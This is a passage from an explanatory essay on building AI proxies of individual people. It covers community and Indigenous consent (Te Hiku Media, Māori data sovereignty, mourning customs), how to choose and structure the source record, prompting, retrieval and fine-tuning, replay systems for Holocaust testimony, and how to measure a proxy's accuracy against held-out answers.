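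The last principle, ethics, puts the community's judgement of harm ahead of the builder's. If a student asks for the winter story in July and the proxy repeats the elder's telling word for word, the answer would score perfectly on a test of accuracy, but her people might consider it the worst the proxy ever gave. The principle also rules out data that portrays a people mainly in terms of what they lack. This is a risk with a base model that has learned about them mostly from outsiders, and researchers have measured errors in how such models simulate groups. Builders also have to think about future use. The files should include a record of where they came from, what the elder agreed to and what remains off limits, because the next laboratory to find them may never meet anyone who knows.

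CARE does not specify who checks whether a project follows its principles. A builder could hold two meetings, write a paragraph about collective benefit and declare the project compliant. The principles are much harder to evade when a community writes them into a licence and holds the data itself.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. It dates from 1990 and belongs to five iwi, or tribes. Its history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), describes a radio show on which Cissy Midtgard interviewed elders who were native speakers, mainly so that listeners could hear the Māori of their home region. The station also taped community meetings and ceremonies, and built up thousands of hours of audio over the decades.

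On 30 May 2013 the station met elders and other native speakers at a marae, a communal meeting place. They passed two resolutions that began the station's move to digital media and confirmed its purpose of passing on the region's language. An online archive followed in 2014, which was important because 84% of the members of the five iwi live outside the Far North.

Transcribing the recordings by hand was slow, so in 2018 Te Hiku obtained funding to teach computers Māori. It asked the public to record speech through an app and collected over 300 hours in ten days, according to the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. It combined this speech with 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers. The project produced an automatic transcription tool and what Te Hiku describes as the first synthetic Māori voice.

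Technology companies then tried to buy the rights to the data, as Gazibara recounts in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, and Te Hiku refused. Peter-Lucas Jones, now its chief executive, recalled that earlier generations had been beaten for speaking Māori. "And now they want to sell our language back to us as a service," he said. A company would have paid once for a copy that Te Hiku could never take back. Selling to a large company might have put decent Māori speech tools on many more phones, but Te Hiku would have had no say over what else the company did with the elders' voices.

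Te Hiku also declined to publish the data openly. It argued that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology, so openness would mainly help companies that already have engineers and computers. Instead it wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. Under this licence Te Hiku is the data's guardian, not its owner, and manages it according to tikanga, or Māori custom. Any benefit goes back to the source of the data.

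The version for its language tools, the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, extends the guardianship to models derived from the data. This closes a gap in CARE, because a company cannot return the tapes and keep the models it trained on them. People may not use the tools for surveillance or tracking, or to build their own collections of Māori text and speech. Anyone who wants access must have intentions that fit Māori customs and values, and *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them. The condition about values may be vague, but Te Hiku can accept that because it holds the data and can refuse access.

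Holding the data has not kept the Māori language out of other companies' models. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech-recognition model it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including more than a thousand hours labelled as Māori. In 2024 Jones complained that proficient speakers had no part in making the global companies' tools. Scoop (2024) reported that Te Hiku's own tools were 92% accurate.

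Te Hiku still had money and partners after the refusal. In 2019 the government invested $13 million in Papa Reo, Te Hiku's platform for Māori and other languages, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. The public broadcaster RNZ has supplied material for training Te Hiku's tools. In 2023 the Māori development ministry helped fund work on a synthetic Māori voice for people who cannot speak (Te Puni Kōkiri, 2023). A government innovation lab adopted the licence, with Te Hiku's permission, as its default for cultural content, as Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* explains.

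Its position is less secure than this record suggests. Waatea News' *Māori media leader warns of serious fallout from radio news cuts* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Jones warned about proposed cuts of up to 30% to tribal stations' baseline funding and the end of the national Māori-language radio news service. The New Zealand Government's *Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori* (2026) later announced $48 million over four years for Māori broadcasting. A guardian that can no longer pay its staff cannot answer requests or challenge misuse, so elders who trust a guardian with their voices also depend on its funders.

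Te Hiku's best-known tools transcribe speech, correct pronunciation and read text aloud. None of them answers questions as a particular elder. The 2013 meeting authorised work on the language, but that permission probably doesn't extend to building proxies of the people on the tapes.

### From data to algorithms

A university could return an elder's tapes and keep the model it had tuned on them. Māori algorithmic sovereignty is an attempt to prevent this. In 2024 Paul Brown of the University of Waikato and his co-authors argued that an algorithm is a use of data, so authority over the data should extend to the algorithm. They rewrote the six principles of Te Mana Raraunga to cover algorithms and proposed using them to examine systems already in operation. Under these principles, the relevant Māori authority would have a say in whether a proxy of a Māori elder should exist, as well as in which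 files go into it.

This argument is strongest for a model tuned on one community's recordings. It is harder to apply to Whisper, because Māori speech is a tiny part of its training data. Māori people could plausibly claim authority over how such a model handles their language, but not over how it transcribes Portuguese.

Brown, West and colleagues (2026), in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, found that New Zealand's universities have no internal means of tracking the Māori research data they hold, so they do not know what or how much they have. This is a more basic obstacle, because recordings must be found before anyone can govern them. Brown and colleagues want universities to label the data with its origins and conditions, and to let Māori exercise authority at the appropriate level, such as an iwi or a hapū (a subgroup of an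 iwi). Under their proposal, universities may support this authority but never claim it for themselves.

In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the Māori technologist Amber Craig says that people at Papawai Marae are considering how to recover data already taken about their land and water and host it on their own land. Researchers at the University of Waikato have used recordings of a living language expert to build a synthetic voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'* (Eley, 2026) reports that even people close to her struggled to tell it from her own voice. Google offered the funding unasked and without restrictions, so Māori can control a project that outsiders fund. The expert can still hear the result and object, but the voice will read out any text it receives,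 and anyone who connected it to a language model would have most of a proxy of her.

For *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) worked with Inuit partners in Canada to define categories of Indigenous knowledge, then used language models to find examples in 417 public documents about the Arctic. They intend the results to support a future chatbot. The partners' priorities included credit for individuals, such as an elder who develops a new word in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered dialect. So far, academics who work closely with communities have checked samples of the output. A fuller check by the communities themselves is still to come, and should happen before anyone uses the chatbot.

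Non-Indigenous communities face the same problem. *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) reports that the board for New Zealand Sign Language wants more Deaf people involved in developing tools that use the language. Its chair, Catherine Greenwood, warned that a misrepresented sign could do serious harm in a hospital or a court.

### Whom to ask about the elder

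The university that wants a proxy of the elder should first check its own records to find out what she signed, who else speaks on the tapes and which recordings it has already shared. It should not build even a demonstration until it has permission. A demonstration would mean copying her voice, perhaps onto a company's servers, and her grandchildren would then have to decide whether to allow the proxy while listening to it.

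The university's first outside approach should be to the body that her people recognise as governing them, and it should begin by asking how that body makes such decisions. Cooper and colleagues recommend working through representative bodies, partly because this balances power better than a friendship between one researcher and one community member. Her family comes next. If a relative says at this point that the idea is distressing, the university will have lost a few weeks, but the community will not yet have had to argue about it in public.

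| Order | Whom the university asks | What a refusal stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The governing body, about how the community decides | Any further approach |
| 2 | The elder's closest relatives | Use of her name, voice and life story |
| 3 | The keepers of particular songs, stories and places | Use of those recordings |
| 4 | The wider community, including members who live elsewhere | Whatever its own rules provide |
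| 5 | The governing body again, with a written proposal | The whole project |

This order is a starting point that the community may change. In some places the family must come first, and in others a single council of elders covers several rows. The keepers of the song may belong to a different people with their own governing body. The university's ethics committee and funder also have to approve, but their approval cannot replace any of the rows.

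Seeking permission should end with a written agreement that people can enforce. In New Zealand, the Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template* is for agreements in which Māori set the terms for the use, control and ownership of their data. An agreement to model an elder would also need to cover the tuned model, anything it generates, and what happens when the project ends.

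Refusal has to be possible at every stage. If the university will build the proxy whatever anyone says, it is only announcing its plans and learns nothing from a "yes." For the same reason, it should ask before it has spent the grant or promised a launch date. It should accept a refusal without demanding reasons, since explaining why a story is restricted may reveal part of it. It should also make clear that the family will get copies of the tapes either way, so that a granddaughter doesn't agree to the proxy just to hear her grandmother.

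### Communities that say no

A community may refuse outsiders much more than permission to build a proxy. The Pueblo of Jemez, in New Mexico, has long kept its language, Towa, unwritten, partly to prevent outsiders from exploiting it. In 2012 the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre, which revived the language palawa kani from the remains of several others, asked Wikipedia to remove its article on the language. The Wikimedia Foundation refused because it did not accept that anyone can hold copyright in a language. In Canada, the Algonquian Dictionaries Project forbids unauthorised data mining and once demanded that improperly extracted data be deleted from AI repositories, according to Azin and colleagues.

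Indigenous language workers themselves give the strongest reason to regret such refusals. Te Hiku's history warns that people who lock knowledge away to protect it may keep it from their own descendants. But it does not follow that outsiders may overrule a community that has weighed this risk. Wikimedia's argument does not help the university much either. Perhaps nobody can own a language, and a student may learn and speak it as she likes, but the elder's proxy would also use a particular woman's voice and present its answers as what her people think.

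Other restrictions concern the dead. In many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, people avoid the name, image and voice of someone who has recently died, so Australian broadcasters and archives place warnings before old footage. In parts of central Australia, people use the substitute name Kumanjayi for the person who has died and for living people with the same name. A proxy that introduces itself by the dead person's name, in that person's voice, breaks these customs.

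The customs vary in length and strictness, and families can lift them. When the Yolŋu singer Gurrumul died in 2017, newspapers called him Dr G. Yunupingu. His family later allowed the public use of his name and image so that his work could continue to inspire people. A builder therefore cannot rely on a fixed waiting period. Someone has to ask the family, at a time when asking is acceptable. The proxy also needs an off switch for times when a death in the community makes it painful to hear.

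### Who speaks for the community

Critics of collective consent often ask who is entitled to give it. In 2006 Microsoft released a version of Windows in Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche of Chile and Argentina. Mapuche leaders went to court, objecting that the company had worked with Chile's education ministry without consulting them. The ministry had no authority from the Mapuche to license their language. A tribal council can raise a milder form of the same problem if a colonial government designed it and the traditional keepers of stories have never accepted its authority.

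Carroll and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing Indigenous nations, which hold rights as peoples, from stakeholders such as charities, health services and businesses. An Indigenous charity may be an excellent partner for the university, but it cannot consent for the nation. It also helps to let the material determine who decides, so that a family decides about its song and a nation decides about its history. Even then, an institution that chooses whom to ask has considerable influence over the answer, because it could pick the body most likely to agree. The university should therefore publish whom it asked and why, and give rival bodies time to object before it builds anything. If two bodies have a credible claim to the same story, the university should leave it out unless both agree.

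Members may also disagree with a decision that the right body has made. Suppose the governing body approves the proxy, but an old man who speaks on two of the tapes objects to being included. The builder should leave him out, because CARE recognises individual as well as collective rights to consent, and the community's approval does not override his refusal. It is harder when the governing body refuses and a great-granddaughter in a distant city, who has no one to speak the language with, badly wants the proxy. The Te Mana Raraunga principles call for a balance between individual and group rights, and accept that group rights will sometimes prevail. If she were asking only to use her own memories, or to practise the language with software, the case for letting her would be strong. But she wants a public institution to generate new speech from a shared record, and her wish alone cannot authorise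 that. The university can still send her the recordings her people allow it to share, and pay someone to teach her the language.

Sometimes no governing body is left to ask. Disease, massacre or forced removal may have destroyed it, and the last fluent speaker may have died decades ago. Even then, someone usually has a claim. Smart and colleagues note that people can feel strongly attached to a language that no one speaks fluently any more. The university should look for descendants, then for neighbouring peoples with kinship ties, and then for regional Indigenous organisations that could advise on who else to approach. Advice from a regional organisation is weaker than a nation's consent, and the university should not present it as equivalent.

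If the search finds nobody, the university can still keep the knowledge from going unheard by preserving and cataloguing the tapes and, where nothing suggests a restriction, letting people listen to them. One could argue that a proxy would also harm no one, but there may be descendants who have not yet learned that the tapes exist. The university should wait for them because they could not take back what a proxy had already told the public in their ancestor's name. If they come forward in ten years, they can still decide to build one.

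## Choosing the record and building the model

Once Ana's builder has permission, they have to decide what to build the proxy from. Besides her interviews and messages, they could use her public posts, surveys she fills in while she is alive, and her friends' memories of her. Each source would produce a somewhat different proxy.

### What each kind of record captures

| Record | What it captures | What it leaves out | Who selected it |
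|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | Stories and reasons in her own words | Whatever nobody asked, and whatever she would not say on tape | The interviewer chose the questions, and Ana chose what to answer |
| Survey answers | Views on many subjects, in a form that is easy to compare and score | Her reasons, her wording and any opinion missing from the options | The survey's designers |
| Private messages | Her everyday voice, and what she told particular people | Most of what she said face to face | Ana, when she wrote them and when she deleted some |
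| Public posts | Opinions she was willing to sign | Doubts, confidences and most of ordinary life | Ana, for the audience she had then |
| Survivors' descriptions | Habits she never noticed and events she never wrote down | What she hid from them | The survivors |

Interviews look like the best of these, but they depend heavily on the questions. Before a team in California recorded the Holocaust survivor Pinchas Gutter for an interactive exhibit, it asked experts on testimony, trauma and museum education which questions mattered most, and drew up a list of 99. Members of the public then talked to his recorded likeness. *How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?* (Artstein, Leuski and colleagues, 2015) found that only about 29% of what they said matched anything on the list. Another 42% were other questions, and the rest were not questions. The team also worried that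 Gutter would leave things unexplained when he talked to an interviewer who knew him well, so it brought in strangers and children as young as eight. Ana's builder could also let a grandchild ask some of the questions.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SPeCtrum*, built models of living people from 19 demographic questions, a pair of questionnaires on personality and values, and a short piece of writing about likes, dislikes and daily routines. When 80 people judged models of themselves, the writing represented them better than the demographics or the questionnaires did, although all three together did best. A builder with only an hour left with Ana might therefore learn more from her account of a typical Tuesday than from her score for extraversion.

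Private messages are a biased record because people seldom text the person they live with. Ana's 3,000 messages could include hundreds about lifts and shopping and almost nothing about her marriage.

Survivors' descriptions need the most care, because they are the only part of the record that Ana did not produce. If her daughter writes "Mum never forgave her sister", a proxy can easily turn this into "I never forgave my sister", which presents the daughter's theory as Ana's own admission. The builder should keep the author's name attached to every description and stop the proxy from restating it in the first person.

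### Putting the record in the prompt

The simplest way to build a proxy leaves the base model unchanged. The builder writes an instruction, such as "Answer as Ana, using only what follows", then pastes in the record and adds the user's question. The model generates its answer from this text but retains nothing afterwards, so the software must resend the record with each new question.

Ana's whole record would probably fit in the input of many current models. Six hours of talk at 150 words a minute comes to 54,000 words, and 3,000 messages of fifteen words each add 45,000. But a model can overlook one sentence in the middle of that much text, and processing all 99,000 words costs money every time the daughter asks something. Builders therefore often have a model summarise the record first.

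Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, tested whether summarising a person's survey answers makes predictions about them worse. For 100 panel members who had each answered 500 questions, they hid some of the answers and had two small OpenAI models predict them. The models did a little over one percentage point better with an organised profile of each person's background, way of making decisions and preferences than with the full transcript, mostly on questions about pricing.

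Ana's family would not notice a gain that small. The researchers also varied the rules for writing the profile, and those results are more useful to the family. The strictest rules allowed only direct evidence and, where there was none, required the summarising model to "say so explicitly rather than fabricating an answer". The loosest rules required it to "infer aggressively". The extra guesses brought no detectable improvement, though a study of 100 people could have missed a small one. Since Ana will not be there to correct wrong guesses, the strict rules look like the better choice. They also produce a list of the subjects she said nothing about.

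On subjects Ana never discussed, the model still answers from the base model's general patterns, though an instruction to admit ignorance makes this less frequent. The builder can partly trace answers to their origin by requiring a dated quotation with each one and using a simple program to check that the quotation appears word for word in the record. This check shows that Ana wrote the sentence, but a person still has to judge whether the answer follows from it. If the prompt contains only a summary, an answer can be traced no further than that summary unless it lists its own sources.

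### Retrieving passages for each question

A second method sends the base model only the parts of the record that seem relevant. The builder cuts the record into short passages and labels each with its date and the person Ana was addressing. Another model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the daughter asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the handful of passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and puts them in the prompt. The base model writes its answer from those passages.

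This makes answers much easier to trace, because the software can display the passages beside the answer. The daughter can see whether her mother was speaking in 2016 or 2023, and to whom. The base model may still add something that isn't in the passages, but she can check the answer against a short text.

Retrieval can also miss the passage in which a person changed their mind. Suppose the interviewer asked Ana about strikes in her final interview, and she replied, "I used to think never. Then the pandemic came." If the builder split the transcript between the question and the reply, the passage containing her reply would not mention strikes. The search may miss that passage but will still find her 2016 message that nurses should never strike. The proxy then gives an opinion she had abandoned and supports it with an accurate quotation. Builders can reduce this risk by keeping each question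 with its answer and always fetching the latest passage on a subject.

If Ana never mentioned the subject, the search still returns the closest passages, even if they are barely related to it. The base model might then receive three messages about hospital parking and use them to write an opinion on strikes. To prevent this, the builder can set a minimum score, below which the software reports that it found nothing. If the minimum is too high, the software will also hide things Ana did say. The builder can also leave out the writing step and show only the passages, which is especially appealing when the question is about a patient's treatment.

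### Training the model further on the record

The third method, fine-tuning, changes the base model. The builder turns the record into examples, each pairing a message sent to Ana with her reply, then continues the model's training with her replies as the text to predict. After several rounds, the model writes like Ana even with none of her record in the prompt.

After her best friend, Roman, died in an accident, the software engineer Eugenia Kuyda trained a neural network on text messages he had sent her, according to Morris and Brubaker, and released the bot to the public. His friends and family had mixed reactions. Roman had written those messages to one close friend, but the bot wrote the same way to anyone who downloaded it.

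Fine-tuning is good at picking up manner, such as Ana's jokes, her punctuation and how she says no, but it is less dependable for facts. A story she told once changes the model's weights only slightly, so the proxy may retell it with the wrong ward or year. When she never discussed a subject, the proxy answers anyway, usually in a closer imitation of her voice than other methods achieve. The training examples make this worse because almost all of them contain a reply. A builder can add examples in which the proxy admits that she never talked about something, but has to write them.

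A tuned model has no source passage to display, so nobody can trace its answer directly. The builder can search the record afterwards for something that supports the answer, but a match does not prove that the answer came from there. Many builders would combine the methods, tuning the model for Ana's voice and retrieving passages for the content. The family should know that sounding more like Ana will also make any unsupported sentence more convincing.

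### One question, six answers

Suppose Ana's granddaughter asks each proxy, "Is it ever right for nurses to strike?" The builder tries this twice, first with the whole record and then without Ana's 2016 message and the passage from her final interview. For the tuned model, removing them means training a fresh copy. The six answers below are invented for illustration.

| Method | With her remarks on strikes | Without them |
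|---|---|---|
| Record in the prompt | "I used to say never. The pandemic changed my mind." | "I could never have walked out on my patients, love, but I understand the ones who do." |
| Retrieval with a minimum score | "I think it can be right now. The pandemic changed my mind." (Shows the final interview and the 2016 message.) | "I found nothing she said about strikes." |
| Fine-tuning | "Never say never, love. I came round to it after that winter on the Covid ward." | "Not while there's a patient in the bed, love." |

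When the record includes Ana's remarks, all three proxies give her later opinion. The tuned one also adds a detail about a Covid ward, although she had retired by then. A family that tested the proxies only on subjects Ana had discussed might well prefer the tuned one, because it sounds most like her.

Without Ana's remarks, two of the proxies produce opinions that a retired nurse might hold, but neither matches what Ana had come to think. Retrieval does better here mainly because of the minimum score. Without that minimum, it would probably have produced an unsupported opinion too, and a strict instruction might have led the prompted proxy to decline to answer.

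Builders can run the same test on a real proxy by removing everything the source said on a subject. If the answer barely changes, the base model was probably supplying most of it.

### Seven design choices

The method of building is only part of the design. Morris and Brubaker set out seven other choices:

- who creates or authorises the proxy
- whether it starts running before or after the person's death
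- whether it speaks as the person or about them
- whether there is one proxy or several
- whether it stays as the person was at death or goes on changing
- whether it has a body, such as a robot or a virtual-reality avatar, or only a chat window
- whether it represents a human or, for example, a family dog

They do not rank these, and they doubt that any has a single right answer. But authorisation, whether the model speaks as the person or about them, and the cutoff at death probably matter most for fidelity.

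Authorisation matters because someone who commissions her own proxy can add information that isn't in the files. Ana can explain a joke in an old message or say that she was angry when she wrote it. A builder who starts after her death has to guess. Launching the proxy early also helps, because she can correct it while it runs. Morris and Brubaker expect many proxies to begin as assistants that answer a living person's emails. The builder must then keep the assistant's emails out of the record, or a later version will treat them as the person's own writing.

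A proxy that speaks as Ana has more chances to be wrong than one that speaks about her, because it has to turn remarks from different years into a single present opinion. This problem is separate from how listeners react to hearing "I".

Setting the cutoff means deciding separately whether to add newly found records from Ana's life and whether to add information from after her death. If her son finds a box of her letters, adding them may make the proxy more faithful to the woman she was, whereas adding this year's news turns it into a guess about what she would think today. A builder can allow the letters and refuse the news, but has to enforce the refusal because the base model's training data may include text from after her death. Otherwise, the proxy may comment on an election she did not live to see.

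The other choices have less effect on accuracy. Separate proxies for Ana's daughter and son could keep her worries about his drinking from him. A lifelike body would make the proxy more convincing but no more accurate.

### Replaying only recorded answers

The strictest design generates no new sentences. One example is Dimensions in Testimony, a collection of interactive interviews with Holocaust survivors and other witnesses. The USC Shoah Foundation, which produces it, films each person answering about 1,000 questions and stores every answer as a separate clip. When a museum visitor asks a question aloud, software turns it into search terms and plays the clip that fits best. Staff later read the logs and link questions to better clips by hand. The foundation promises interviewees and their families that it will not edit or censor any answer.

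*Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs* (Gamber, 2025) counts more than a dozen museums that use the interviews. The Illinois Holocaust Museum has extended the method to Kizito Kalima, a Tutsi survivor of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, according to Axios' *Holocaust museum adding Rwandan genocide to AI interactives* (2025). The USC Shoah Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) reports that three of the interviewees had died by early 2020. One of them was Aaron Elster. Visitors in Illinois were still getting answers from his recording eight years after his death, according to CBS News' *Holocaust survivor Aaron Elster still telling his story in death* (2026).

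Pinchas Gutter was the first subject, and his case shows how much recording the method needs. Five days of filming in March 2014 produced 1,420 clips. The team then let about 120 people talk to him on a screen while hidden operators chose the clips. Artstein and colleagues found that the clips directly addressed at least 58% of what people asked. The team listed the important gaps and filmed Gutter for two more days, after which a person could find a suitable clip for 95% of new questions.

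The software did less well. In *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction*, Traum, Georgila and colleagues (2015) gave the first automatic version 400 questions, all of which had a suitable clip. At one setting it declined to answer 20% of them, played a suitable clip for almost two thirds and played an unsuitable one for 16%, so about one in five of its answers was wrong. A more cautious setting cut the unsuitable clips to 10 or 11% of questions but raised the share it declined to 30%. This was a prototype, and linking more questions to clips should have improved it since. The figures do not show how well it recognised questions that Gutter had never answered, because the test contained none.

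Even this design can attribute a false statement to someone. The team recorded Gutter saying that he didn't know or couldn't answer, partly by asking him questions and telling him not to answer them. If the software fails to match a visitor's question, it plays a clip in which he asks the visitor to repeat it. If it fails again, it plays one in which he says he doesn't know. If the microphone twice garbles a question about Gutter's sister, the visitor could leave believing that he had forgotten her.

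Still, an invented sentence is harder to catch than a wrong clip, because it answers the visitor's question exactly, while a wrong clip usually answers a different one. One team of researchers in *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026) warns that language models without suitable sources make up plausible names and accounts. One exposed invention in Holocaust testimony could help Holocaust deniers. Some institutions are going ahead with AI avatars of witnesses anyway. In *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*, Ginsburg (2026) calls it a sacrilege that Germany's Social Democratic Party made a woman persecuted by the Nazis speak again.

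### What replay cannot do

Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, point out that visitors can't interrupt a replayed witness to ask what a word meant or to hear more about a detail. Recordings also go out of date. During the 2015 trial at the Illinois museum, a visitor asked Gutter's likeness how old he was, and it played a clip in which he gave his birth year, said that it was now 2014 and invited the listener to work out his age.

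The hardest losses to judge are answers to questions about new events. Eva Kor, who survived medical experiments at Auschwitz and died in 2019, became known for publicly forgiving the Nazis. If a visitor asks her recording something she never addressed, it plays a clip in which she asks the visitor to rephrase the question or declines to comment. A generative version could answer a question about forgiveness in Rwanda, probably by extending what she said about Auschwitz. Kozlovski and Makhortykh warn that she might not have agreed with the answer. She forgave the Nazis in her own name, so a builder has little reason to make her model forgive anyone else's persecutors.

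They suggest a compromise in which a generative version says "I" only when it quotes the survivor and introduces everything else with a disclaimer. For example, if asked about a part of the camp that Kor never saw, it could say so and then cite another prisoner's account. Visitors could ask far more, but the disclaimers would have to work every time, and visitors would still hear the other prisoner's memories in Kor's voice and see her face speaking them.

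With replay, visitors' questions also determine what they hear. Someone who asks Kor's recording only about forgiveness will hear little of her anger. For *AI-mediated Holocaust survivor testimony and historical consciousness* (Leask and Nally, 2026), Leask interviewed eight staff at the Sydney Jewish Museum, who explain to visitors how the recordings work, outline the survivor's life and help them think of questions. Leask and Nally conclude that visitors without such help may engage superficially or inappropriately. The study is small and relies on the staff's own account of their work, but a family using Ana's recordings at home would have no such help.

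Replay would work very well for questions about Ana's first night shift, but it couldn't answer any about the hospital's latest pay offer. Her family could also fill gaps in her recordings the way the team did with Gutter's interviews, and they wouldn't need a studio. While she is alive, they could question a first version of her proxy for a few weeks, write down what it fails to answer, and record her again. If she declines some of those questions, the builder should keep a list of them, so that the finished proxy declines them too.

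## Testing the model while the person can still answer

While Ana is alive, the proxy's builder can check its answers against hers to find out how often it is wrong. In the basic test, the builder chooses questions whose answers are not in the record, asks Ana and the proxy separately, and counts how often they agree. Researchers call Ana's answers "held-out" because the builder keeps them from the model. If her opinion of hospital parking charges were already in the prompt, the proxy would only have to copy it.

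Suppose Ana answers 200 multiple-choice questions and the proxy picks the same option on 138 of them, or 69%. That figure means little by itself. If Ana often changes her answers, no proxy could do much better. A model that knows almost nothing about her might also do nearly as well as the proxy.

### Normalised accuracy

Two weeks later, Ana answers the same questions again without looking at her earlier answers. She picks the same option on 160 of them, or 80%. On the other 40, she may have misread the question, had no settled view or been in a different mood. It seems unfair to blame the proxy for missing answers that Ana herself does not give twice, so researchers often divide its accuracy by hers:

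0.69 ÷ 0.80 = 0.86

The proxy's normalised accuracy is 86%, but it gets only 69% of the answers right, with 62 of the 200 wrong.

A perfect model could also score more than 1. Suppose all the questions are yes-or-no, and Ana gives her usual answer to each 89% of the time. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is 0.89² + 0.11², or about 0.80. A model that always picked her usual answer would match 89% of her first answers, so its normalised accuracy would be 0.89 / 0.80, or about 1.11. Ana's proxy scored 0.86, so it could improve by more than the 0.14 that separates it from 1.

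The score also rises when the person is less consistent. If Ana had repeated only 140 of her answers, the proxy would have scored 0.99 with the same 62 mistakes. A builder should therefore report both rates as well as the ratio.

### What the record added

The builder also needs to know how well a model would do without Ana's record. They tell the base model only her age, sex and town, then ask it the same 200 questions. It matches 128 of her answers, or 64%. Six hours of interviews and 3,000 messages therefore added ten correct answers, or five percentage points.

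Researchers call such a comparison a baseline. Without one, the builder might credit Ana's record with all 138 matches, when a rough idea of what women her age think would have produced most of them.

Even the ten extra answers could be luck. Suppose exactly one of the two models was right on 40 questions, the proxy on 25 and the basic model on 15. If the record made no difference, each of the 40 would be like a coin toss, and the proxy would still get 25 or more right about one time in thirteen. Measuring a small gain therefore takes many people, although a test of one person can detect a large gain.

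### A thousand interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked for their life story and their views on current issues, and made up follow-up questions as it went. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as religion, family and confidence in institutions. They also took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

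An earlier version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reported normalised accuracy on held-out survey questions. The latest version, from November 2026, replaces those results with the raw accuracy of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below divides raw accuracy by 79.5%, the share of answers that participants repeated.

| What the model received | Normalised accuracy, earlier version | Raw accuracy, latest version | Latest version, divided by 79.5% |
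|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 74% | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 82% | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 83% | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 86% | 72.8% | 92% |

In both versions, the interview added about ten points of normalised accuracy over demographics alone. The demographic model did little better than always choosing the most common answer in the sample, which was right 59.3% of the time. Models with interviews did better than models with survey answers on people's background, work and religion, but worse on their attitudes.

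Park and colleagues also deleted a random 80% of each interview, and accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which may encourage a builder with limited time. Ana's last few hours of recording may therefore add little to her proxy's score on multiple-choice questions, but they could still be the only source of a story her grandchildren want to hear.

The interviews did not help with the economic games, in which players decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with both kinds of data was off by 0.29 on average, the demographic model was off by 0.27, and guessing the average choice was off by 0.28. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves but not how they act when something is at stake. Ana may sincerely say in an interview that she would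 always lend her son money, and her proxy will probably repeat it, but she might refuse him if he asked.

### Nineteen new studies

Park and colleagues have not released their interviews to the public, but *Twin-2K-500*, by Toubia, Gui and colleagues, provides a data set that anyone can use to build digital twins. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The first twins matched held-out answers with 71.7% accuracy, which is about 88% of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers. They also reproduced about half of the experimental effects that the researchers checked. But nobody had yet compared them with models that knew only demographics.

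Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The team, mostly from Columbia University, invited the same participants back for 19 new studies and registered in advance what it would measure. The studies involved 1,784 people and covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The team put the same new questions to each person's twin, a model that had been given all of that person's earlier answers.

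The team gave partial credit for near misses. If someone chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by one step out of a possible six and scored 0.833. Scores on this measure look high even for bad models, because random answers are often fairly close.

| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
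| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the 14 demographic facts made no detectable difference to accuracy, but it did improve the correlation. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins. It runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. A correlation of 0.197 is weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the one between height and intelligence.

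A model's answers can correlate better with people's real answers without being more accurate. For example, suppose two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel a lack of control, and one answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time and doesn't distinguish between them. Their full twins, which are given more information about each person, might answer 3 and 5. These answers rank the two people correctly but are still one point off each time.

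For a proxy that speaks as one person, accuracy is the more important measure. Ana's daughter wants to know what her mother thought, so she could not use a ranking that only shows whether her mother felt it more strongly than other people did. A company could use that ranking to find the customers most likely to buy something.

The twins did relatively well on outcomes about cognitive skills, personality and technology. They did worse on politics and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable. This matters for Ana's family because whether nurses should strike is a political question, and the proxy may well give whichever answer sounds more respectable.

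Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The team also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any model or setting was 0.232.

### Five distortions

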